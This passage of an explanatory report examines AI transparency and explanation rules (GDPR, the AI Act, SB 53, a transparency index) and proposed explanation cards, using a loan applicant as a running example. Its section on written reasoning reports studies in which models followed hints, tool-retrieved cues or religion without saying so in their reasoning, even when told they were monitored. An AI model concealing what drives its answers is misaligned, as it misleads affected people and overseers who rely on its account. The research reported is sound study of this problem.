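| How the decision came about | Who owes her an explanation | Under which provision |
|---|---|---|
| The formula refused her automatically | The lender | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
| The lender relied heavily on a credit agency's score | The agency | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
| A loan officer weighed the score against other evidence | The lender | AI Act, Article 86, once it covers the system |

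In the first case, she can write to the lender today. The lender must normally reply within one month, free of charge. In a good reply, the lender would tell her that the formula used her income, savings and two late payments, that the late payments did the most to lower her score relative to the average applicant's, and that she would have been approved with savings of 16,000. She could also ask for the data itself and have any mistakes corrected.

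But she has to know to ask. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* points out that the GDPR requires organisations to tell people how they use their data, even when no automated decision is involved. Organisations must also disclose automated decision-making of this kind even if nobody asks, but in practice the lender may do so in a privacy notice that she accepted without reading. From December 2027, a lender whose system falls under the AI Act must also tell her that it used a high-risk system.

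Neither right entitles her to the technical documentation, the full logs or the error rates for self-employed people. She might find some of this in the instructions for use published in the public database, or persuade an authority to look at the rest.

For consumer loans, a third law may give her more than either. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask the lender for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and its effect on the decision. The processing need not be fully automated, so this would cover the case where the loan officer weighed the score against a letter. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review its decision. National laws implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

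## Rules for general-purpose models: what must be documented

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many jobs, while the three-weight formula does only one. A lender could give such a model an applicant's form, her bank statements and a letter from her employer, and ask whether to approve the loan. The company that trained the model would never see her application. In rules for companies that train these models, "transparency" mainly means documents about the model.

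### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on their models. Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter has three measures, and the first includes a form for providers to fill in.

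Signing the code is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies. Of the 13 companies covered by *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven had signed in full, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI had signed in part. The other five, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed.

Tick boxes on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* show who receives each entry: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", meaning companies that build the model into their own AI systems, such as a lender that builds a loan system on it. Model providers must give downstream providers their entries without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only if the AI Office asks, and it can ask only for what is strictly necessary for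 the task at hand. The table shows some of the fields.

| Field | What the provider writes | Authorities | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | A general description, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Uses that the provider intends, or those it restricts | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means for model integration | The instructions, infrastructure and tools needed | No | Yes |
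| Data provenance | Ticks for sources such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the training process | The main stages and what the model is optimised for | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made key design choices in training | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect identifiable biases | Methods for dealing with biases in the training data | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | A figure in megawatt-hours | Yes | No |

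"Decision rationale" means the company's reasons for its own decisions, not the reasons for a model's output. A provider might write that it trained the model on people's preferences to make its answers more useful. This would count as explainability under the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, which included the reasons for design choices, but it would not help the applicant find out why the model advised against her loan.

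No field on the form requires the provider to explain an individual output or report test results, so the lender could not learn from it how often the model misreads a bank statement. The lender also would not see the entry on bias, although it may be held responsible for biased loan refusals.

Part of this is reasonable, since a provider can't explain a decision it knows nothing about. But the lender may owe the applicant an explanation. It again depends on the provider for the means to give one, and the form has no field for that.

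The form also has no column for the public. The Act separately requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the code encourages them to consider publishing more, as Wan and colleagues note. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticises the wider trend towards disclosure "behind closed doors" and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create trust and accountability.

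### What California requires companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to developers of the most advanced models, relies much more on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

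Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes two main documents that these developers must publish. The first is a "frontier AI framework" explaining how the developer identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models, and governs its own use of its models. The second is a transparency report summarising a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and safety measures.

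The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protects employees who report violations. The bill's digest, reproduced by CalMatters, mentions an earlier California law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

None of these duties requires a company to explain an individual output. The framework must explain only how the company handles catastrophic risk. Readers might expect more from SB 53's title, but this is hardly a fault, since a law on catastrophic risk has little reason to require explanations of loan refusals.

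### An index of what companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured companies' disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose model"). They call a company transparent if it "discloses significant information about its practices to the public" (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*). Under ISO/IEC 12792, this would count as organisational transparency, which is secondary in that standard.

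The latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Wan and colleagues applied them to one flagship model from each of the 13 companies.

| Domain | Indicators | Some of the subjects | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, data workers' pay, computing power, energy, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, capabilities, risks, release | 13.8 |
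| Downstream | 36 | Usage, monitoring, acceptable-use policies, whistleblower protection | 17.8 |

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public information, with some help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then reply and disclose more, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

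The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. (Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the higher figures fit their average.)

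The average in 2024 was 58, but the two years' averages are not directly comparable. For 2025, the team replaced more than half of the indicators, made several others stricter, left only nine unchanged and scored some companies for the first time. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

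Only one indicator, "intermediate tokens", comes close to measuring whether a company explains its model's outputs. Intermediate tokens are the text that many models generate before their final answer, in which they appear to work through the problem. A company earns the point if users can see this text or a summary of it. OpenAI earned it for its o3 model by showing summaries and justifying its decision not to show the full text, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

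A company can also earn the point by showing users nothing, as long as it justifies that choice. The team's sample answer for companies describes a developer that withholds most of this text so that competitors can't train their own models on it. A company could therefore score 100 without explaining any output. If the applicant's lender used IBM's model, she could find out that it cost about $10 million to build, but the Index would give IBM no credit for helping her find out why the model recommended against her loan.

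Another relevant indicator covers system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Reading a system prompt would sometimes explain an output, for example if it included an instruction never to recommend loans to people under 21. OpenAI did not score the point for this indicator.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

A general-purpose model's output is harder to explain than the loan formula's. If each word in a 500-word letter counts as an input, an exact Shapley calculation would have to consider 2^500 combinations of words. The output may also be a paragraph of advice, which has no score or threshold on which to base a counterfactual explanation.

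The model's intermediate text, usually called a chain of thought, could be a convenient way to explain an output because it is in plain language, concerns that one output, and is already written. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. If it doesn't, it may be a justification in ISO/IEC's sense, but not a rationale.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer, researchers often plant a hint in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that for some kinds of hint, the reasoning was faithful in as few as 25% of cases.

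Those models are now old. A follow-up study tested 12 models with downloadable weights on six kinds of hint. The hint was mentioned in the reasoning 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6%. The second figure matters more to an applicant, who would probably receive a letter based on the final answer. Both figures come from a keyword search, which can detect a mention of the hint but not an admission of relying on it.

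Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter test. They gave 15 recent models questions about topics such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue to the user's views. The cue either stated the user's preference or left the model to infer it, and it appeared either in the user's message or in something a software tool had supposedly retrieved, such as an email. The reasoning counted as disclosure only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference, because a model can mention a preference without saying that it is following it.

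They combine two rates:

unstated adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − disclosure rate)

If a model follows the cue in half of its answers and discloses this in 40% of those, it would follow the cue without saying so in 30% of its answers (0.5 × 0.6). In the experiment, the cue-following rate across all models was between 43% and 58%, depending on how the cue was delivered.

All 15 models disclosed a cue less often when it came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap in disclosure between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this gap. Instructing them to name the sources of relevant information narrowed it for seven models, but sometimes only because they disclosed cues in the user's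 message less often.

The exact disclosure rates are uncertain because an AI model judged the reasoning, and a second AI judge gave higher rates for every model. However, the second judge reproduced the main findings, so the direction of the effect is more certain. The result is worrying for lenders whose AI agents look up files. If an agent retrieved an email in which a branch manager complained about self-employed borrowers, the email might influence its recommendation without appearing in its reasoning. Gema and colleagues did not test loan decisions, so this example is an extrapolation.

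*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for unstated biases by asking them to act as loan officers. The models received 2,500 synthetic applications in pairs meant to differ in only one respect. A factor counted as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

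In one pair of applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model did not cite religion in either case. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 more approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

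The effect is small, and the models in this experiment are no longer the newest. The models also often cited the factors the researchers tested, which ruled those factors out as unstated biases. But an applicant who received the first version of the reasoning would wrongly think her debts alone had decided the matter.

Some evidence is more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. It also describes experiments that cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes to test whether the reasoning affects the answer. Reasoning that affects the answer can still leave out something important.

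### Two readings of the gap

One argument for requiring only documents is that outsiders can already verify them. An official can compare a reported figure for energy use with the electricity bills, for example. If the law required companies to explain every output, many would probably hand over the model's written reasoning, and nobody could tell from the text alone whether it left out the deciding factor. A person who trusted a false explanation could be worse off than one who got none.

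This defence is right about written reasoning but overstates how well documents can be checked. Wan and colleagues report that only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts outsiders would need to reproduce their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although such overlap can inflate a model's results. Much of the documentation can be verified only in principle, or only by an authority that requests more information.

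The defence also leaves out explanations that people can check. Arcuschin and colleagues only had to change the applications and compare the model's decisions. A lender could do the same for one applicant by running the model many times with and without her employer's letter and comparing how often it recommended approval. A single rerun would prove little, because these models can give different answers to the same question. The lender would discover only the influences it thought to test, but could still give the applicant a reason that did not depend on the model's own account.

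On the other reading, the rules leave people without reasons they may need. This is most serious for people who use a general-purpose model directly. The applicant can ask her lender, which in the EU may be legally required to give her an explanation. If someone asks a chatbot whether he can afford a loan, the EU rights to an explanation probably don't apply, because he has received advice and no organisation has made a decision about him. He can ask the chatbot to explain its answer, or read a summary of its reasoning if the company provides one, but neither the EU form nor SB 53 gives him a way to check these explanations.

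## Explanation cards: documenting the explanation itself

An explanation can be correct and still mislead its reader. Model cards and datasheets don't prevent this, because they describe a model or its data, not what a reader may conclude from a particular explanation. In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards, which a provider attaches to an explanation to state where it holds and which conclusions the reader should not draw. The cards bring together documentation and explanation, which most standards keep separate.

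### How a correct counterfactual misleads

In Günther and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. But the counterfactual describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, and her age and income will both be different when she reapplies.

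Whether her plan works depends on the model's decision boundary, which separates the combinations of inputs that lead to approval from those that lead to refusal. The three-weight formula has a straight boundary, so extra savings never hurt an applicant. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can have a very irregular boundary. Günther and colleagues trained a forest of 20 trees on Californian census data to predict whether people had a high income. For one person, working more hours than the counterfactual specified changed the prediction from favourable back to unfavourable.

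A bank might well use a better-behaved model, but the applicant cannot tell this from the counterfactual.

### Three assumptions

People who act on a counterfactual usually assume that going beyond the advice does no harm, and that the advice will still hold if their other circumstances change slightly. They may also assume that it would work for people like them. According to *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), stability still lacked a proper definition for counterfactuals.

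Günther and colleagues define all three assumptions. In their notation, f(x) is the model's score for inputs x, and the bank approves the loan if f(x) ≥ t. The refused applicant is x₀ and the counterfactual is x_C.

| Assumption | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Going further than the advice does no harm | f(x + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0 and every x in a set of approved points that includes x_C |
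| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still works if other inputs change somewhat | There are bounds l < x_C < u such that f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u |
| Stability around the input | The same change works for similar applicants | There are bounds l < x₀ < u such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) whenever l < x < u |

The symbol e_j stands for a one-unit step in feature j with all other features fixed. The lower and upper limits for each feature, l and u, define a box, which may be unlimited in some directions.

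The three-weight formula is monotonic in savings and income, but the advice to have savings of 16 is not stable because it gives only the smallest change that flips the decision. It brings the applicant's score to exactly 2.0, so if her income fell from 50 to 49, she would score 1.96 and the lender would refuse her again.

Advising her to increase her savings by 13, to 17, would be safer. She would then get the loan as long as her savings stayed above 16.5, her income stayed above 48.75 and she had no more late payments. The same increase would also work for any applicant with two late payments, an income between 48.75 and 60, and savings between 3.5 and 12.

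### When an explanation is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) argues that an explanation is useful only if the reader can learn something from it about the model's behaviour that the prediction alone did not reveal.

Suppose the applicant knows that the lender's model belongs to some class of functions, such as decision trees. Her score narrows the class to F_predict, the functions that would give her that score. The explanation narrows it to F_explain, the functions that would give her both the same score and the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

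Pr(F_explain|_S ⊊ F_predict|_S) > 0

where S is a random sample of applicants and "|_S" means that only the scores of people in the sample count. In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a set of scores that was possible before.

If the applicant knew that the lender used a linear formula, she could work out the whole formula from the three weights and her own score, so that explanation is as informative as possible. A letter that only repeated her score would not help her rule out any possible formula.

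Feature attributions, which divide a score among the inputs, can fail this condition when the model is complex. SHAP, the most popular attribution method, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for points that share at least one exact input value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate each person in a sample in a tiny region that avoids all those points. For any scores assigned to the sample, some tree produces them and still gives her the same attribution, so she can't rule out any pattern of decisions about other people. Any finite number of further attributions would not help her do so.

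A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2^K different outputs and lacks this freedom, so SHAP is informative for such trees.

An ordinary counterfactual has a similar weakness, because it shows the model's decision at only one point. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest possible change is informative, since the model must also refuse everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is, but in practice search software does not provide that guarantee. In the 2026 proposal, Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if it comes with either kind of stability. Monotonicity in one feature is not enough, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual in every other feature.

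The condition is strict because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty, although an applicant might reasonably guess that her bank's model is not wildly irregular. It is also lenient, since an explanation can meet it by determining the model's decisions only in a region too small to matter. Günther and colleagues call the condition necessary but by no means sufficient, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

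### A card for a refused loan

Günther and colleagues built their loan card from the South German Credit data, Ulrike Grömping's 2019 correction of a widely used dataset. According to *german*, a documentation page for the programming language R, the older version contains 700 good and 300 bad loans from 1973 to 1975, with bad loans heavily oversampled. The dates explain the small sums in Deutsche Mark (DM).

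The card tells an applicant that the system refused the loan because she has no savings, and suggests that she open a savings account and save 100 DM. The rest of the card says how far she can rely on this.

| Circumstance | What the card says about it |
|---|---|
| Savings | The advice holds for any amount above 100 DM |
| Checking account | The advice holds only if she does not open one |
| Housing and possible other credits | These do not affect the prediction |
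| Job, number of dependants and other features | Changes may lead to another refusal |
| Similar applicants | Those under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 DM get the same refusal and the same advice |

The warning about the checking account is the most useful part, because someone who follows advice to open a savings account could easily open a checking account on the same visit, and a counterfactual alone would not have warned her.

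The model behind the card is a single decision tree, which makes the regions easy to find. The tree reaches each decision through a series of tests, such as whether savings exceed a certain amount. A search program first finds a counterfactual, and the tests that lead to its approval define a box in which everyone gets the loan. To find the similar applicants, Günther and colleagues take the refused applicant's box and keep the part from which the same change leads into the approval box.

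The regions cover only features that a person might be able to change, so an applicant aged 26 cannot tell from the card whether turning 27 would invalidate the advice, even though growing older while saving was the problem in the opening example. The advice on the card is also to save 100 DM, but approval is guaranteed only above that amount, so she would be wise to save a little more.

A second card, for the income predictions, shows why cards need to state monotonicity. Its advice to someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice still holds if the person works longer hours, but not if they get a degree above a master's, so a doctorate could bring back the unfavourable prediction.

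### SHAP and a card for a doctor

SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's prediction, dividing it into an average and one contribution for each feature:

f(x₀) = Φ₁(x₀) + … + Φ_d(x₀) + E(f(X))

Here d is the number of features, Φ_j(x₀) is the contribution of feature j and E(f(X)) is the average prediction. In the loan example, the three contributions add up to −2.0, so the applicant's score is 0.8, compared with the average of 2.8.

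To calculate a contribution, SHAP uses v(S, x), the average prediction when the features in a set S keep the person's own values and the others take values from the data. It measures how much v changes when feature j joins S, and takes a weighted average over every set S that leaves out j:

Φ_j(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ j, x) − v(S, x) )

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for both together. In the loan formula, the change for late payments is −1.2 in every case, so the weighted average is also −1.2. When features interact, a feature's contribution can depend on the values of all the others.

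Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age contributes −0.22 to the prediction. A plot of many patients shows this contribution rising with age and reaching about zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar contributions, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk generally increases with age.

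None of these has to be true. In one of their plots, the contributions rise with age, but the prediction for the highlighted patient falls when only his age increases. The contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may change along with age and outweigh age's own contribution. The plot is a reliable guide to the prediction only if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate functions of each feature, like the loan formula.

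Their SHAP card tests whether the model is close enough to additive for patients like this one. It takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and plots age's contribution to each neighbour's prediction. For each neighbour, software then varies the age, records how the prediction changes, and shifts the resulting curve to pass through that neighbour's point on the plot. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the card warns against this reading.

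The same model produced both a usable card and the misleading plot, so a provider cannot test a model once and approve all its explanations. The dotted lines are weaker evidence than the loan card's box, which covers every possible applicant within its limits. The lines cover only the neighbours in the dataset, so another patient in the same region could fall outside them.

### Moving responsibility to the provider

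The main practical argument for the cards is that the provider, unlike the reader, can examine the model. Günther and colleagues want providers to state in advance what people can conclude from an explanation, so readers don't have to work it out themselves.

This would make it easier to hold a lender to its statements. If a lender states on its card that savings above 16.5 are enough while income stays above 48.75, and it refuses an applicant who meets both conditions, the card was wrong or the lender has changed its formula. An auditor could look for such errors by submitting test applications that meet both conditions. A card is therefore easier to check than a datasheet's account of how someone collected the data. But the example cards have no expiry date, and a lender that refits its formula every year would need to add one.

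Günther and colleagues also argue that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act and support explanations to affected people under Article 86 and the GDPR. The argument is stronger for affected people. Article 13 instructions cover a whole system, while a card covers one output, so the provider would have to build card-making into its software. For applicants, a card would fix a weakness of counterfactuals, which the EU's Court of Justice has suggested may be a sufficient explanation. An applicant given an accurate counterfactual without a card could follow it for two years and still be refused.

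Lenders may object that cards reveal too much about their models. A card for a decision tree can show the exact values at which decisions change, while a counterfactual alone shows the decision at only one point.

### Tabular data and the cost of guarantees

The method covers tabular data, in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as income or age. Günther and colleagues leave text and large language models to future research. A box of similar inputs is hard to define for an employer's letter, so a lender that gave such letters to a general-purpose model could not produce this kind of card.

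Even for tabular data, guarantees can take a lot of computation. A single tree contains its own boxes, but a forest combines many trees whose boxes overlap. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) note that one exact method is impractical for forests of a reasonable size and its faster version loses the guarantee. They used a newer method, FACET, that keeps the guarantee and runs efficiently.

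A lender could also offer advice that is likely, but not certain, to change the decision. *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022) uses random forests to find ranges of values that change a decision with high probability. Amoukou and Brunel point out that people often don't follow advice exactly, which makes a range more useful than a single figure. A card based on their method would have to state the probability, because some applicants would follow the advice and still be refused.

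Günther and colleagues also warn that no single card works for every method and audience, so someone has to design each type. They concede that the SHAP card is still more technical than the loan card.

### Tests with users

The proposal does not include a user test of the cards, but two experiments tested the cards' central idea of giving people ranges. VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 laypeople refused loan applications. Some participants saw a single counterfactual for each application, and others saw, for each feature, a range within which approval was certain. Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which change would most likely get the loan approved, or whether the system would approve a new application. Those who saw ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single counterfactuals.

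Participants' written comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people given single points, 45 assumed that an application close to the counterfactual would probably succeed. Only 14 of the 127 people given ranges assumed this, while 59 checked whether the figures fell inside the ranges. The comparison somewhat favours ranges because they contain information needed to answer some of the questions, but applicants need that information too.

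The benefit was smaller in another task. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI model's help. Only those given ranges did significantly better than those given no explanation, and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. When participants later had to predict the model's output without seeing it, no type of explanation helped significantly.

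People shown ranges also chose to rely on the model more often than those given no explanation. That was reasonable in this experiment because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. It would be a problem if a card made people trust a model that the card warned was unstable. Neither experiment included such warnings, so it remains unknown whether applicants would take into account one saying that a new job may void the advice.

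VanNostrand and colleagues also found a need that the loan card doesn't meet. In their experiment, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the system recommended particular values, especially when the advice seemed illogical, such as a suggestion to request a larger loan. An applicant may read on the card that she shouldn't open a checking account and still want to know why having one should count against her.

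## Whether explanation should count as transparency

Whether explanation counts as transparency matters when a lender documents its system or explains its decisions, but doesn't do both. If a contract or regulation requires only "transparency", the definition determines whether a lender that publishes thorough documents but never gives reasons has met the requirement. The definition matters little to applicants whose lender sends an explanation card with every refusal, because that lender documents and explains at the same time.

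### The argument from purpose

People who want to include explanation usually argue from what transparency is for. Their argument has two premises:

1. Transparency exists so that people can understand decisions and contest the wrong ones.
2. Documents about a system do not enable people to do this.

They conclude that explanation, which does enable it, belongs to transparency.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar chain from the EU expert group's guidelines. In this chain, trustworthiness depends partly on transparency, organisations achieve transparency by making outputs explainable to the people affected, and those people can use the explanations to contest decisions.

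The first premise is true of refused applicants, but the safety certifiers and accident investigators in IEEE 7001 want information for other reasons. The argument still holds if contesting decisions is only one purpose of transparency among several. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) defends a more general version, in which transparency requires answering the questions that stakeholders need answered. According to the paper, treating transparency as a property of the system in isolation leads to "tokenistic disclosures". On this view, a lender that can't tell the applicant why it refused her isn't transparent to her, however much it has published.

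The second premise is true of a neural network but false of the three-weight formula if the documents include the weights and the threshold. Documents often leave out this kind of information. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, three documentation frameworks, three quantitative studies of model cards and ten actual cards, and found that developers mostly wrote about capabilities and reliability and overlooked explainability, fairness and user autonomy.

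The step from the premises to the conclusion is weak because two things can serve the same goal without being the same property. Explainability and contestability, both named in the title of Schmude and colleagues' paper, share a goal, but nobody infers from this that contestability is a kind of explainability. A lender's complaints desk also helps people contest decisions, but few would call it a form of transparency.

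Someone who counts explanation as transparency could answer that an explanation informs people about the system, whereas a complaints desk does not itself do so. That is a good answer, but it changes the argument. If transparency means giving people appropriate information, explanation already counts, and the appeal to purpose is unnecessary.

### What it takes to contest a decision

The argument also assumes that an explanation is enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote (2026) doubt this in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* and distinguish three purposes that information about an algorithmic decision can serve. The last row of the table applies these purposes to the loan.

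| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at issue | Using the model on anyone at all | A future decision about one person | A past decision about one person |
| Starting point | Developers and decision-makers must show that the model is reliable | The person accepts the decision | The person thinks the decision is wrong |
| Who has to make sense of the details | Experts | A layperson | A layperson, perhaps with expert help |
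| Loan example | Error rates for self-employed borrowers | Savings of 16,000 would be enough | The late payments belong to someone else |

A counterfactual explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant reapply successfully usually won't help her challenge the decision. She needs to know about things she can change, such as her savings, in order to reapply, but to allege discrimination she needs to know whether the lender would have approved her if she had been of another race or sex, with everything else the same.

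One such counterfactual may not be enough. In Huang and Grote's example, a rejected job candidate who is a woman and not white might still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but a white man with the same record would have got an interview. Finding this requires testing combinations of features as well as single ones. With three yes-or-no features there are seven possible changes to test, including changes to a single feature, and with ten there are 1,023. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to send can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of their own.

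Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an explanation can reveal a mistake in a model without showing that the contested decision is wrong. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. If she is right to find this absurd, the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, but its decision about her could still be correct. They prove that this limit applies to counterfactuals and two other popular methods, even when the person's intuition is sound.

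They name three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is a mistake in the person's data that changes the result when someone corrects it. Another is relevant information that the model never considered, such as handwritten drafts from a student whom software accuses of cheating. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, including the random numbers they start from, and other choices would have produced other models that perform about as well. If d̂ is the decision of a model drawn at random from these, then

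Pr(d̂ is wrong) ≥ min{Pr(d̂ = approve), Pr(d̂ = refuse)}

If 70 out of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 of them must be wrong, whichever decision is right. This does not prove that refusing her was a mistake, but it would give her good reason to ask a person to review her application.

None of this evidence is an explanation in the usual sense. If transparency covers whatever people need to contest a decision, it must also cover the applicant's data and the decisions of models the lender never used. Few supporters of counting explanation as transparency seem to want a definition that broad.

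Explanations can still start a challenge to a decision. Huang and Grote require only evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, and a strange explanation might provide that. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision, which is a higher standard.

### Three arguments for separation

People who want separate definitions can point to differences in what documents and explanations are about, who supplies them and how others check them.

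Documents describe a system, while explanations usually concern an output. Huang and Grote's distinction between justification and contestability supports this division. A model card helps people judge whether a lender should be using its model, but a lender could be right to use the model and still decide one application wrongly. Huang and Grote acknowledge an opposing view, from the philosopher Dishaw, that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. The two categories also overlap in practice, because logs document single outputs and global explanations cover whole models.

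The second difference is who supplies the information. The company that trained a model knows where the data came from, while the lender knows what the applicant wrote on her form. This is a sensible reason to give the two companies separate duties but a poor reason to define explanation and transparency separately, since a lender that builds its own formula supplies all the information itself.

The third argument is better. An auditor can check a document for completeness against a template. But an explanation can be complete and still be false, so someone has to test its fidelity, for example by changing an input and rerunning the model. An auditor who used one checklist for both might certify a lender whose letters cite the wrong reasons.

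But documents can also be false, and an auditor who cares about error rates should measure them again. Different tests also don't imply different properties, since mechanics test a car's brakes and seat belts in different ways and both count as safety.

Several works separate explanation from transparency without arguing for the distinction. Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list transparency about data and process apart from interpretable models and from inspecting outputs afterwards. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) states that explainability "complements transparency". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a country's transparency requirements and its treatment of explainability methods separately, under one heading. The two scores still overlap, because the top score for transparency requires documentation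 of "decision-making logic".

The main objection to separating explanation from transparency is that a company could call a system transparent even when the people it affects cannot learn why it made its decisions. A lender could publish its whole neural network, refuse to give reasons for its decisions, and still truthfully advertise its transparency. A definition that also required an explanation, as UNESCO's does for serious decisions, would prevent this.

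Supporters of keeping explanation separate from transparency can reply that a rule should require explanation explicitly, as Article 86 of the AI Act does. Defining transparency to include explanation doesn't guarantee that an applicant gets one, because the EU expert group's definition lets records and disclosure replace it. She is better off with a separate duty to explain than with a broad definition that allows such substitutes. But if a rule mentions only transparency, she needs the broad definition to claim an explanation.

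### Lipton's reverse ordering

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as two kinds of interpretability. Transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from the model.

In this scheme, a model can be transparent because a person can work through the whole calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because experts understand how the training method behaves. The three-weight formula is transparent in all three ways. A large neural network isn't transparent in any of them, but it can still have post-hoc explanations. Lipton compares this to people, who can give reasons for their decisions although nobody can find those reasons by examining their brains.

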